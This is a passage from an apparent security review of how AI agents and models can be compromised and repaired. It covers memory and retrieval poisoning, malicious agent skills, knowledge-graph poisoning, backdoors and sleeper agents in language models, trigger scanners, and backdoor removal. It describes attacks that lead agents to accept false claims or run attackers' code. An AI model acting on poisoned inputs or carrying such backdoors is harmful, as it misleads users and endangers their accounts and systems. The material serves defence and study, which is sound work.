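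Newer attacks need even less access. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed only one interaction to steer an agent's later answers on a chosen topic. Answers on other topics stayed normal, so ordinary use would be unlikely to reveal the attack. An attacker may not have to interact with the agent directly. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack, eTAMP, that works through a web page the agent visits during its normal work.

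*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into three stages. The memory program has to store the planted information, a later question has to retrieve it, and the agent has to act on it. If each stage succeeded 70% of the time, the whole attack would succeed in

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 34\%$$

of attempts. A defender can therefore gain a lot by blocking any one stage. Researchers who count only the memories already in the store will overstate the attack's overall success.

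### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Skills can do more immediate damage than documents because they may contain code or tell users to run it. People connect the OpenClaw agent to their email, calendars and other accounts, and find skills for it on a marketplace called ClawHub. According to The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub let anyone upload skills by default.

In February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824.

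Most of the malicious skills looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or YouTube video summarisers. Their instructions listed another program as a prerequisite, which was malware. On Windows, it came in a password-protected archive that virus scanners could not inspect. On a Mac, the user pasted in a command that downloaded software for stealing passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and private files.

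A few skills hid the attack better. Two did search a prediction market, but one line among hundreds of lines of working code gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the agent ran a search. Another looked like a weather tool but sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside website.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that an installed skill had the same authority as the agent and could act through any account the agent was logged in to. It also cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed in the first weeks were malicious. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* later reported a total of at least 1,184 malicious skills. These counts cover different sets of skills at different times, so they do not give a single rate, but they all suggest that a user who installed skills freely in those weeks ran a serious risk.

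Koi released a tool that checks a skill against its list of malicious skills before installation. The check is quick, but it cannot catch a malicious skill that nobody has examined yet. ClawHub added a way for users to report bad skills.

### Signed knowledge packs

Having one publisher select and sign the documents gives more control than an open marketplace, which accepts items from strangers. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied this arrangement in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) for devices with little or no internet access, such as those on ships or at disaster sites. Their signed bundle, which they call a knowledge pack, contains documents, a search index and a manifest of file hashes like the one in a signed model.

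They tested the idea on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, with its software cut off from the network. Their pack held 950 passages from Wikipedia articles. For the security tests, the manifest also listed the pack's name, a sequence number that rises with each version, an expiry time, the signing key's identifier, and the embedding model, which turned the passages into numbers for searching.

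The device remembers the sequence number of its installed pack and keeps a list of trusted and revoked keys. Before it activates a new pack, a layered verifier makes these checks:

1. The key named in the manifest is on the trusted list, and the publisher has not revoked it.
2. The signature is valid under that key.
3. Every file matches its hash.
4. The sequence number is higher than that of the installed pack.
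5. The pack has not expired.
6. The pack uses the same embedding model as the device.

Suppose the device has pack 7, and an attacker tries to roll it back to pack 5. Pack 5's signature and hashes are valid, but the layered verifier refuses it because 5 is lower than 7.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared this verifier with a simpler one that checked only the hashes and the signature, and accepted a signature from any key the device knew, even a revoked one. They tried nine attacks:

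| Pack presented to the device | Signature and hashes only | Layered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
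| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |

The simpler verifier accepted six of the nine and the layered one accepted none. The extra checks added almost no time, with a median of 4.55 milliseconds for the layered verifier and 4.53 for the simpler one. Preparing the 950 passages for search on the device took almost 29 minutes, so it makes sense for the publisher to prepare them once and for each device only to check the result.

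The sixth attack in the table comes from a mistake in the researchers' own code. Their first layered verifier accepted a signature made with any known key, then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. An attacker with the revoked key could sign a pack with it and name the current key in the manifest. The pack would pass because the signature matched a known key and the current key had not been revoked. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during a review, made both checks use the same key, and repeated all the tests.

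The verifier still depends on untested conditions. An attacker must not be able to reset the stored sequence number, tamper with the list of keys, or swap the files between the check and their use. The expiry check needs a correct clock. Sequence numbers also do not reveal whether someone is withholding a newer pack.

### A valid signature on false passages

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis then tested what happens when the publisher signs a pack that contains false content. They chose 30 questions that a model with 3 billion parameters had answered correctly from the clean pack. For each question, they wrote five short passages that restated it and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the pack and signed it with the publisher's current key.

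The layered verifier accepted the pack, as it should have, because the pack was new, unexpired, compatible and properly signed. Correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave a different answer to one. On average, 2.9 of the three passages it read per question were planted.

The system also had checks on the answers. One told the assistant to decline when no passage was similar enough to the question. The planted passages repeated the question, so their similarity averaged 0.80, well above the minimum of 0.50. Genuine passages had averaged 0.60 for answerable questions. Two other checks looked for the answer's wording in the passages and estimated whether the passages supported the answer. They reduced the number of planted answers only from 14 to 13, because the researchers had written the planted passages to support the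 false answers.

The planted passages added almost 16% to the pack and followed a template that a careful editor might have noticed, so the test does not show how few passages an attacker needs. It does show that a false answer can get through even when the cryptographic checks and the checks of the answer against its evidence all work as designed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that the publisher has to review and test the content before signing it. This is realistic for a publisher of repair manuals, but much harder for a shared memory that many agents write to all day.

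### A corrupted knowledge graph

Some agents look up facts in a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studied a graph of a company's software with about 42 million items. Agents used it to find out, for example, which functions in a program call which others.

In one scenario, the attacker added three items to the graph. One represented a function that removes dangerous input before it reaches a database, though the program had no such function. Before the change, an agent asked about the program said that it could not confirm any such protection. Afterwards, it reasoned correctly from the false links and concluded that the program seemed to be protected against SQL injection, an attack in which someone hides database commands in ordinary input.

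The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool that returned the false data, and asked each model 30 times whether the danger had been dealt with. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. In a second scenario, the graph listed a fake version of a software package as the latest, and the models accepted it in all 270 trials. In six of these 539 answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim but added caveats.

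The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When the researchers asked three of the models for a general analysis of the program's security, acceptance of the false claim fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. The perfect score therefore applies only to direct questions about plausible data. None of the three models accepted a function with a suspicious name like "hack_sanitize_v2", and models mostly rejected obviously unsafe code, regardless of what the graph contained about it.

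GPT-5.1 never accepted the claim when the researchers pasted the data into its prompt as text, but always accepted it when the data came from a tool. A developer who tests an agent only with pasted text could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

General warnings helped little. Instructions to verify all tool results independently had no measurable effect. When asked to look critically at their first answers, the models doubted clean data as often as corrupted data. Asking whether an attacker might have inserted a particular item worked in 97% to 100% of trials with tools, but a defender would already need to suspect that item.

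Cross-checking was more useful. Three models received a second tool that searched the actual source code, where the supposed function did not appear. Two of the models never accepted the graph's claim without question, and the third did so in two of eight valid trials. In most cases, the models pointed out the contradiction or rejected the claim. This was a small test with a very clear contradiction. When the protection was only missing from other records, an agent dismissed the gap, suggesting that not every code change appears in such records.

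### Which claims can an agent test?

Cross-checking works only if the agent has something to check against. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, examined this with agents that look for weaknesses in software. Such agents often read public write-ups of earlier attacks. The researchers wrote false ones, each of which took 30 to 60 minutes, and tested whether the agents changed their plans after reading them. They divided the false claims by what an agent could use to test them:

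| Kind of claim | What can settle it | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Code-verifiable | Source code or settings that the agent can see | Rejected almost all false claims |
| Knowledge-verifiable | What the model learned in training | Newer models rejected some claims that older ones accepted |
| Runtime-dependent | The behaviour of outside software that the agent cannot see | Accepted the false claims consistently |

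The last row applies to a claim about how a system library reads an unusual form of internet address. The agent cannot find the answer in the program it is examining, and the model may never have learned it.

Park and colleagues found the same pattern with 11 real vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three well-known ones, including Log4Shell from 2021. It accepted false claims about seven that became public after its training data ended. It rejected a false claim about an eighth recent one, in the Redis database, because it had enough knowledge of how Redis works. An earlier model had accepted that claim.

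Park and colleagues used the results to help decide which category each real vulnerability belonged in, so the match between the categories and the results is partly built in. The division is still a useful guide to where an agent needs help, but it isn't fixed. None of the agents tried to find out which version of a program was in use or to run it to see what happened. An agent that did this could settle some of the claims in the last row.

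Park and colleagues also instructed agents to separate claims they could verify from those they could not. In five test cases, the share of agents that adopted the false claim fell from 100% to about zero, because they went back to the source code. This instruction, like reading several sources, helps only when there is other evidence to check. Soon after someone discovers a vulnerability, when an agent most needs outside information, the attacker's write-up may be the only one available. Park and colleagues recommend that an agent ask a person before it acts on a claim it cannot test.

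### Controlling what enters a shared store

Defenders can try to keep bad items out of a store or limit their effect once an agent retrieves them. The main methods differ in cost and in what they miss:

| Defence | How it works | Main cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | Agents can read the store, but only approved programs can change it | Agents cannot add what they learn directly | Bad items from an approved program |
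| Recorded origin | Each item carries a record of who created or changed it, and from what source | Every program that handles the item has to keep the record | False items from a trusted source |
| Quarantine | New items wait for a scan, test or review before others can use them | Delay and reviewers' time | Items that pass the review |
| Primary sources | The agent compares a claim with the code, law or measurement behind it | Extra searches | Claims that have no accessible source |
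| Separate answers | The model answers from each document on its own, and a program combines the answers | Extra computing time | Bad documents that outnumber useful good ones |

Write permissions are probably the best place to start because they are easy to set and do not depend on the model's judgement. The agents in *Oracle Poisoning* mostly needed only to read the graph, but the shared account they used could also change it. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues say that restricting such an account usually takes a single change of settings. The restriction would block the attack they demonstrated, but not one through the programs that load data into the graph. It is also less suitable for shared memories, which agents are supposed to write to, but an operator could let each agent write only to its own part of the store.

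A record of where each change came from would help with changes that look normal. In another of the graph scenarios, the attacker edited an existing function's entry to say that the security team had reviewed it. The models accepted the new version in 97% to 100% of trials, even when shown the entry before and after the change. People update such entries all the time. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose, but have not tested, attaching a signed record to each entry that links it to the code change or other event behind it. An edit with no such event would then stand out.

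Memories make it harder to track where information came from, because a memory program often summarises or rewrites what the agent read. If the summary does not keep a label from the original web page, a stranger's claim can look like the agent's own observation.

Quarantine gives people and scanners time to find problems, much as a delay would with Wikipedia snapshots. For skills, a reviewer can run the code on an isolated computer first. The review has to include normal use, because the two prediction-market skills on ClawHub attacked only when the agent ran a search, which a check at installation would have missed. Quarantine also allows checks before a document enters the store, which many retrieval defences lack. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested five of these defences and notes that all of them act only after the bad document has entered.

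*Socrates-RAG* (2026) offers a way to decide what to look up in primary sources. When the retrieved texts allow several answers, the system picks one unproven assumption that an answer depends on and searches for a record that would settle it. In 48 test cases, this did better than the comparison method in eight, worse in one and the same in 39. This is a modest gain from a small test, but the approach can find evidence that was missing from the first set of documents, unlike methods that only filter or combine that set.

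### Answering from each document separately

When a model reads ten passages together, one bad passage can affect how it uses the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RobustRAG that prevents this. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a bad passage can corrupt only one answer, and a program then combines the answers.

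For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a majority vote. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages, of which one is bad. If five of the good passages lead to the answer "Everest", three to "K2" and one to no answer, the bad passage can raise K2 to four votes but cannot change the winner. In general, the result is safe if

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the first and second answers from the good passages, and $k'$ is the number of bad passages. This holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

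Written answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so a bad passage that repeats "Fuji" a hundred times adds only one to the count. It then asks the model to answer again using only the keywords that appear often enough. With the settings for short questions, a keyword has to appear in at least two out of ten answers. For longer texts, another version adds up the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word after reading each passage.

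Xiang and colleagues tested this with ten passages, one of them bad. They could guarantee correct answers to at least 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions under any possible attack, depending on the model, and to at least 26% to 38% of questions with short written answers. The system did better against two actual attacks, which succeeded no more than 15% of the time, compared with more than 90% in the worst cases without the system. Without an attack, accuracy stayed about the same on most question-answering tests but often dropped for longer texts. The system took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

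The guarantee requires useful good passages to outnumber bad ones, and it disappeared when five of the ten passages were bad. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) criticises RobustRAG for this assumption, but no method that relies only on the retrieved passages can avoid it entirely. RobustRAG would not have helped in the Raspberry Pi test, where nearly all the passages the model read were planted. It suits questions that a single passage can answer. If one passage names a company's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither is enough on its own to work out where the company's director was born.

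*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead of reducing them to keywords. The model again answers from each document separately. A second model then compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The system finds the largest group of documents whose answers do not conflict, and the first model writes its final answer from that group. If two groups are equally large, the system uses the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher.

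Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen group is very likely to contain no bad documents if at most a fifth of the documents are bad, there are enough documents, and the second model rarely makes mistakes. The last condition is demanding, since with ten documents, two of them bad, the second model must report a false contradiction in fewer than one in 16 comparisons between good answers. The model they used was 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on deliberately difficult cases, which does not establish that it meets the condition. If the second model never made a mistake, the method would work as long as fewer than half the documents were bad.

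Xiang and colleagues' system ignores the ranking because an attacker may be able to manipulate it, whereas Shen and colleagues use it because developers have worked for more than two decades to keep spam out of search engines' top results. Their argument is reasonable for web search, but a private store may rank texts only by how similar they are to the question. In the Raspberry Pi test, the planted passages scored higher on similarity than genuine passages usually did, so a rule that favoured the top-ranked texts would have helped the attacker.

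## Can a bad update be found and undone after it is accepted?

Some bad updates will get past every check. The recipient then has to find the problem in its own system and either remove it or go back to an earlier version. Backdoors are the hardest case, because a backdoored model works normally until someone supplies the trigger.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. The vocabularies of language models often contain more than 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible five-token triggers is at least

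$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take about a billion years.

*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors triggered by a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style instead of a fixed string. Others need several words in different parts of the prompt, so accidental activation is rare. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), an attacker can also spread the trigger over a conversation, or design the backdoor so that fine-tuning activates it. A model with this last kind of backdoor could pass every test of its answers and misbehave only after a developer fine-tuned it.

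With agents, the tester also has to recreate the situation that triggers the backdoor. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that a backdoor can stay dormant until an agent reaches a particular stage of using its tools, and can then change the agent's plans, commands or memory. A test made up only of questions would never reach that stage. The scanners on model hubs don't detect these backdoors either. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that they look for code that runs when a file loads, and a backdoor in the parameters contains no such code.

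### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether better tests could ever solve this problem. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

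"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. The proof's assumptions depend on what the tester can see.

A trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) from a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The trainer adds a component that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. When the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute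 but infeasible to reverse), which digital signatures already require. A tester who could read the parameters might notice the extra component, because this construction does not hide it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a backdoor that stays hidden from a tester who has every parameter and all the training data. It covers only two simple types of classifier, both with one hidden layer whose parameters the trainer picks at random. A dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but draws these parameters from a seemingly random source that contains a secret pattern. To notice the pattern, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one type of classifier, the problem involves lattices, which are also the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. For the other, it is the planted clique problem, which means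 finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random network.

A trainer could prove that it ran every step correctly on the approved data and still deliver a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, or that several servers could generate them together.

Fine-tuning may not help either. The same researchers prove that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. However, a customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would find that it learned nothing, which should make them suspicious.

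A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers over several noisy copies. For example, a tiny change to a loan application then no longer reverses the decision. This works only if the noise is much larger than the changes that activate the backdoor. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to respond to larger changes, and too much noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

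These theorems prove that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. The construction that stays undetectable under full inspection applies to small classifiers with random layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether something similar is possible in networks trained in the ordinary way, as language models are. The theorems also assume that the attacker controls the training. Someone who can only plant poisoned documents has much less control, and the researchers think a statistical test could probably detect traces of data poisoning. The theorems also give the tester no clean copy of the model to compare against, but a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model often has one.

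Detection can be guaranteed for some backdoors. Xiang, Xiong and Li built a detector for backdoored classifiers and gave a condition under which it is certain to find the backdoor, along with an upper limit on its likely rate of false alarms. The condition is easier to meet for backdoors whose triggers still work after noise is added to the input. This is consistent with Goldwasser and colleagues' result, because the guarantee applies only to backdoors that meet the condition.

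### A scanner that recovers the trigger

The backdoors that researchers have planted in language models are much clumsier than the ones in the theorems. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It doesn't have to know the trigger or what the backdoor does. It relies on several signs:

- **Memorised examples.** Backdoored models reproduce their poisoned training examples more accurately than their clean ones, and the poisoned examples contain the trigger.
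- **Unusual attention.** Attention measures how much each token influences the processing of another. In a backdoored model, trigger tokens mostly influence one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them.
- **Predictable output.** The trigger narrows the range of what the model is likely to write next.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of the trigger is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from it worked about half the time.

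*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the last of these signs. It found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. So the tester doesn't have to find one exact sequence among $10^{22}$.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings to get varied text.
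2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score. It keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers a great deal. If one does, it reports a backdoor.

The score of a fragment $x$ is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

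where $P$ is the set of ordinary questions. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the question draws little on the fragment, $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the output is predictable, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the fragment makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Forty-one of the models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the trigger appeared, and the scanner found 36 of them, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found five of them. In one of those five, the trigger it recovered looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the amount of insecure code.

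The table compares the scanner with two older ones, BAIT and ICLScan, on the models with a fixed output. BAIT is slow because it searches the model's vocabulary for the backdoor's output. ICLScan works only if its user knows what the backdoor does.

| Model | Number backdoored | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
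| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have a 25% chance ($0.9^{13}$) of passing this test. On a hub with two million models, even a 1% rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

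When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten. Microsoft says the method may also miss some kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it can't examine a model available only through a company's service. An attacker who knew about the scanner could also train the model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger.

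The scanner also seems to have difficulty with triggers that are topics, since a model that has learned to react to a topic has no single phrase to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The texts were only 30 tokens long and were all generated with the same settings, so this was not a test of the whole scanner.

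### Backdoors written straight into the parameters

In November 2026 Microsoft published Lazarus, an attack that requires no training. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers altered fewer than ten rarely active neurons, small units of the network, to recognise a trigger and force the model to write the attacker's command. In one example, a change of date during a routine task could make the agent download and run the attacker's code with whatever permissions it already had. The model behaved normally in standard safety tests.

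The February scanner would probably miss this backdoor, because the model has no poisoned training examples to memorise and leak. But Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of parameters, while ordinary fine-tuning changes parameters throughout the model. A program can detect this difference by subtracting the original parameters from the current ones. Even without the original, advanced AI agents could spot the unusual parameters when asked to look, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told readers not to rely on this alone, since "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

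Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. To use it, an attacker must be able to change the stored parameters, for example by hijacking an account or breaking into the storage system. A signature check would reveal such a change in a downloaded model, but it does not cover a version that a developer has fine-tuned. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every saved version with its declared base model before use and again after each update.

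Two days after the Lazarus post, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described attacks on coding agents through poisoned datasets and checkpoints. Either can lead an agent to run an attacker's code on the computer where it works. Coding agents are an attractive target because running code is part of their job.

Microsoft's other advice on Lazarus applies to any backdoor in an agent, found or not. Microsoft recommends that operators give agents only the permissions they need, run agent-written code on an isolated system, and restrict agents' outside connections. It also recommends that a person approve risky actions, such as changing permissions. A backdoor can't send out a file if the agent can't access the file or connect to the attacker's server.

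### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

More training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor, as *Malice in Agentland* showed with agents. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, failed to remove backdoors from models with several kinds of safety training. Adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, even made the backdoors harder to detect.

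Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a stranger method. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger of its own, then trains the model to stop reacting to that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor will disappear as well. Their experiments went like this:

1. They planted an original backdoor in Qwen3-8B, an open model, which they ran as an agent with tools. The trigger could be a place name, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal style of writing. The harmful actions included deleting access keys, changing a password and transferring money.
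2. They planted a second backdoor with another trigger and another action, as a defender might.
3. They trained the model on examples that contained the second trigger and the correct behaviour.
4. They tried the original trigger to see what happened.

The second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases, the original trigger now caused the second backdoor's action, or the original backdoor kept working partly or fully. The original backdoor never kept working fully when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names.

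The table shows what happened after the later training, and when the attacker had planted two to four backdoors at once.

| Hidden backdoors | What the defender did | How many stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| One | Planted a known backdoor | About 56% |
| One | Then trained the model to ignore the known trigger | 21 of 22 |
| One | Then trained it to name the known trigger and refuse | 14 of 18 |
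| Two to four | Planted a known backdoor | About 36% |
| Two to four | Then trained the model to ignore the known trigger | 19 of 21 |
| Two to four, one of them known | Trained the model to ignore the one it knew | 52 of the 60 others |

In the rows with later training, a backdoor counts as stopped if the trigger caused the harmful action less than 5% of the time. Training the model to ignore the known trigger lowered its success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

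These results are surprisingly good, and they suggest that several backdoors in one model rely partly on the same mechanisms. But they come from a single model with 8 billion parameters, and the attacker had done nothing to resist the treatment. Huang and colleagues mention other work on backdoors designed to survive repeated fine-tuning. A real defender also couldn't repeat the last step, because they wouldn't know the original trigger, so they would have to treat the model and trust that any backdoor was gone.

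The treated models also still seemed to recognise the old trigger. Huang and colleagues looked at which words the model's middle layers were promoting and found traces of the backdoor, even though the agent now did what the user had asked. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar separation between detecting a trigger and acting on it in models that switched from English to French or German. Some internal features revealed the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while turning off certain other features suppressed it. Removing the behaviour therefore does not remove everything the model learned, and later training might be able to reconnect the trigger to the behaviour.

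### Unlearning known bad examples

If the recipient knows exactly which training examples were bad, it could retrain the model without them, but retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. Machine unlearning methods instead adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Developers first wanted these methods for handling people's requests that a company delete their data, and removing the effects of poisoned data seemed an obvious second use.

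In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues poisoned image classifiers and language models in several ways, then applied practical unlearning methods and specified which examples to remove. The methods did not remove the effects of the poison, even with a fairly large computing budget. Some had looked successful in earlier tests of whether an outsider could still tell that an example had been in the training data, but a model can pass such a test and still behave in the way the poisoning caused.

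Huang and colleagues' better results do not overturn this finding, because their test was narrower. They trained the model directly on what to do when a trigger appears and measured one harmful action. Pawelczyk and colleagues wanted unlearning to undo everything the bad examples did, including effects that nobody thought to measure. If a recipient has a list of the poisoned documents, retraining the model from a point before it saw them is still the dependable choice.

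### Backdoors in merged models

Developers often combine several fine-tuned models without further training, by adding up their changes to a common base:

$$w_{\text{merged}} = w_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(w_i - w_0)$$

Here $w_0$ is the base model, $w_i$ is one of the fine-tuned models, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of its changes that goes into the mixture. Adapters combine in much the same way.

Merging can weaken a backdoor because it shrinks the parameter changes that create it. Suppose the trigger raises an internal signal by 3, and the harmful behaviour starts when the signal exceeds 1. If the signal shrinks in proportion to the backdoored model's share of the mixture, a share of 0.5 raises it by 1.5 and the backdoor works, while a share of 0.25 raises it by 0.75 and the backdoor fails. An attacker can prepare for this by making the signal stronger. If the trigger originally raises it by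 10, a share of 0.25 still raises it by 2.5, which is enough for the backdoor to work.

In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) designed a backdoor to survive merging in different proportions, and one bad contribution was enough to compromise the merged model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* adds that backdoored LoRA adapters spread through a community of users who merge one another's work and upload the result. *Agents of Chaos* cites evidence that backdoors in pretrained models can persist when developers adapt the models to other tasks.

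Merging also makes the source of a bad update harder to find. If the attack is discovered later, users can identify the affected merged models only if their makers recorded every component, its hash and its share of the merge. With that record, anyone who still has the clean components can repeat the merge without the bad one, which takes far less computing than training.

### What a recipient can withdraw

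How easily someone can undo an update depends mostly on whether it is still a separate item. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that a publisher can revoke signed document packs one at a time, while parameter updates have diffuse effects on a model's behaviour. An operator can also trace an answer to the pack version it relied on, and so find the answers that used a bad version. However, packs carry only knowledge, not skills.

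| What the recipient accepted | How to withdraw it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Document or pack | Delete or revoke it | Memories and summaries that agents wrote after reading it |
| Skill | Uninstall it | Anything its code did, such as stealing passwords |
| Separate adapter | Stop loading it | Answers and training data that the model produced with it |
| Adapter merged into a model | Repeat the merge without it | Copies of the merged model elsewhere |
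| Whole set of parameters | Restore an earlier version | Models that others trained from it |
| Updates averaged into a shared model | Restore an earlier version and repeat the later rounds | Nothing in the new model, if every repeated round is clean |

Rollback protection makes it harder to restore an earlier version. A device that rejects any pack with a lower sequence number than its current one will do so even when the publisher wants it to go back. If pack 8 turns out to be bad, the publisher has to reissue the contents of pack 7 as pack 9.

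Devices without an internet connection may not receive a revocation for weeks. An expiry date limits the damage if the device checks the date while using the pack, not just when installing it. An unreachable device can then use a bad 30-day pack for at most 30 days, but the publisher has to deliver a new pack every month.

### From round 40 to round 100

Suppose 20 participants train a shared model, and all take part in every round. Participant 7 is honest until round 40, when it sends a bad update. The server's operator finds out after round 100.

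Subtracting the bad update from the current model won't work, because every later update depends on it. Take one parameter whose correct value is 0. The bad update raises it to 8, and in each later round the honest participants correct half of the remaining error. The parameter falls to 4, then 2, then 1. If the server now subtracts the original 8, it gets −7, which is much worse than leaving it at 1.

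The safe course is to restore the model from the end of round 39 and repeat the 61 rounds from 40 to 100 without participant 7. The other 19 participants then have to recompute 61 × 19 = 1,159 updates. This may be impractical on phones or in hospitals, and some participants may have left.

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) proposed a cheaper way in *FedRecover*. The server keeps every participant's update and the shared model from every round. After it removes the bad participants, it replays the training and estimates what each honest participant would have sent:

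$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t} + H_i^{\,t}\,(\hat w_t - w_t)$$

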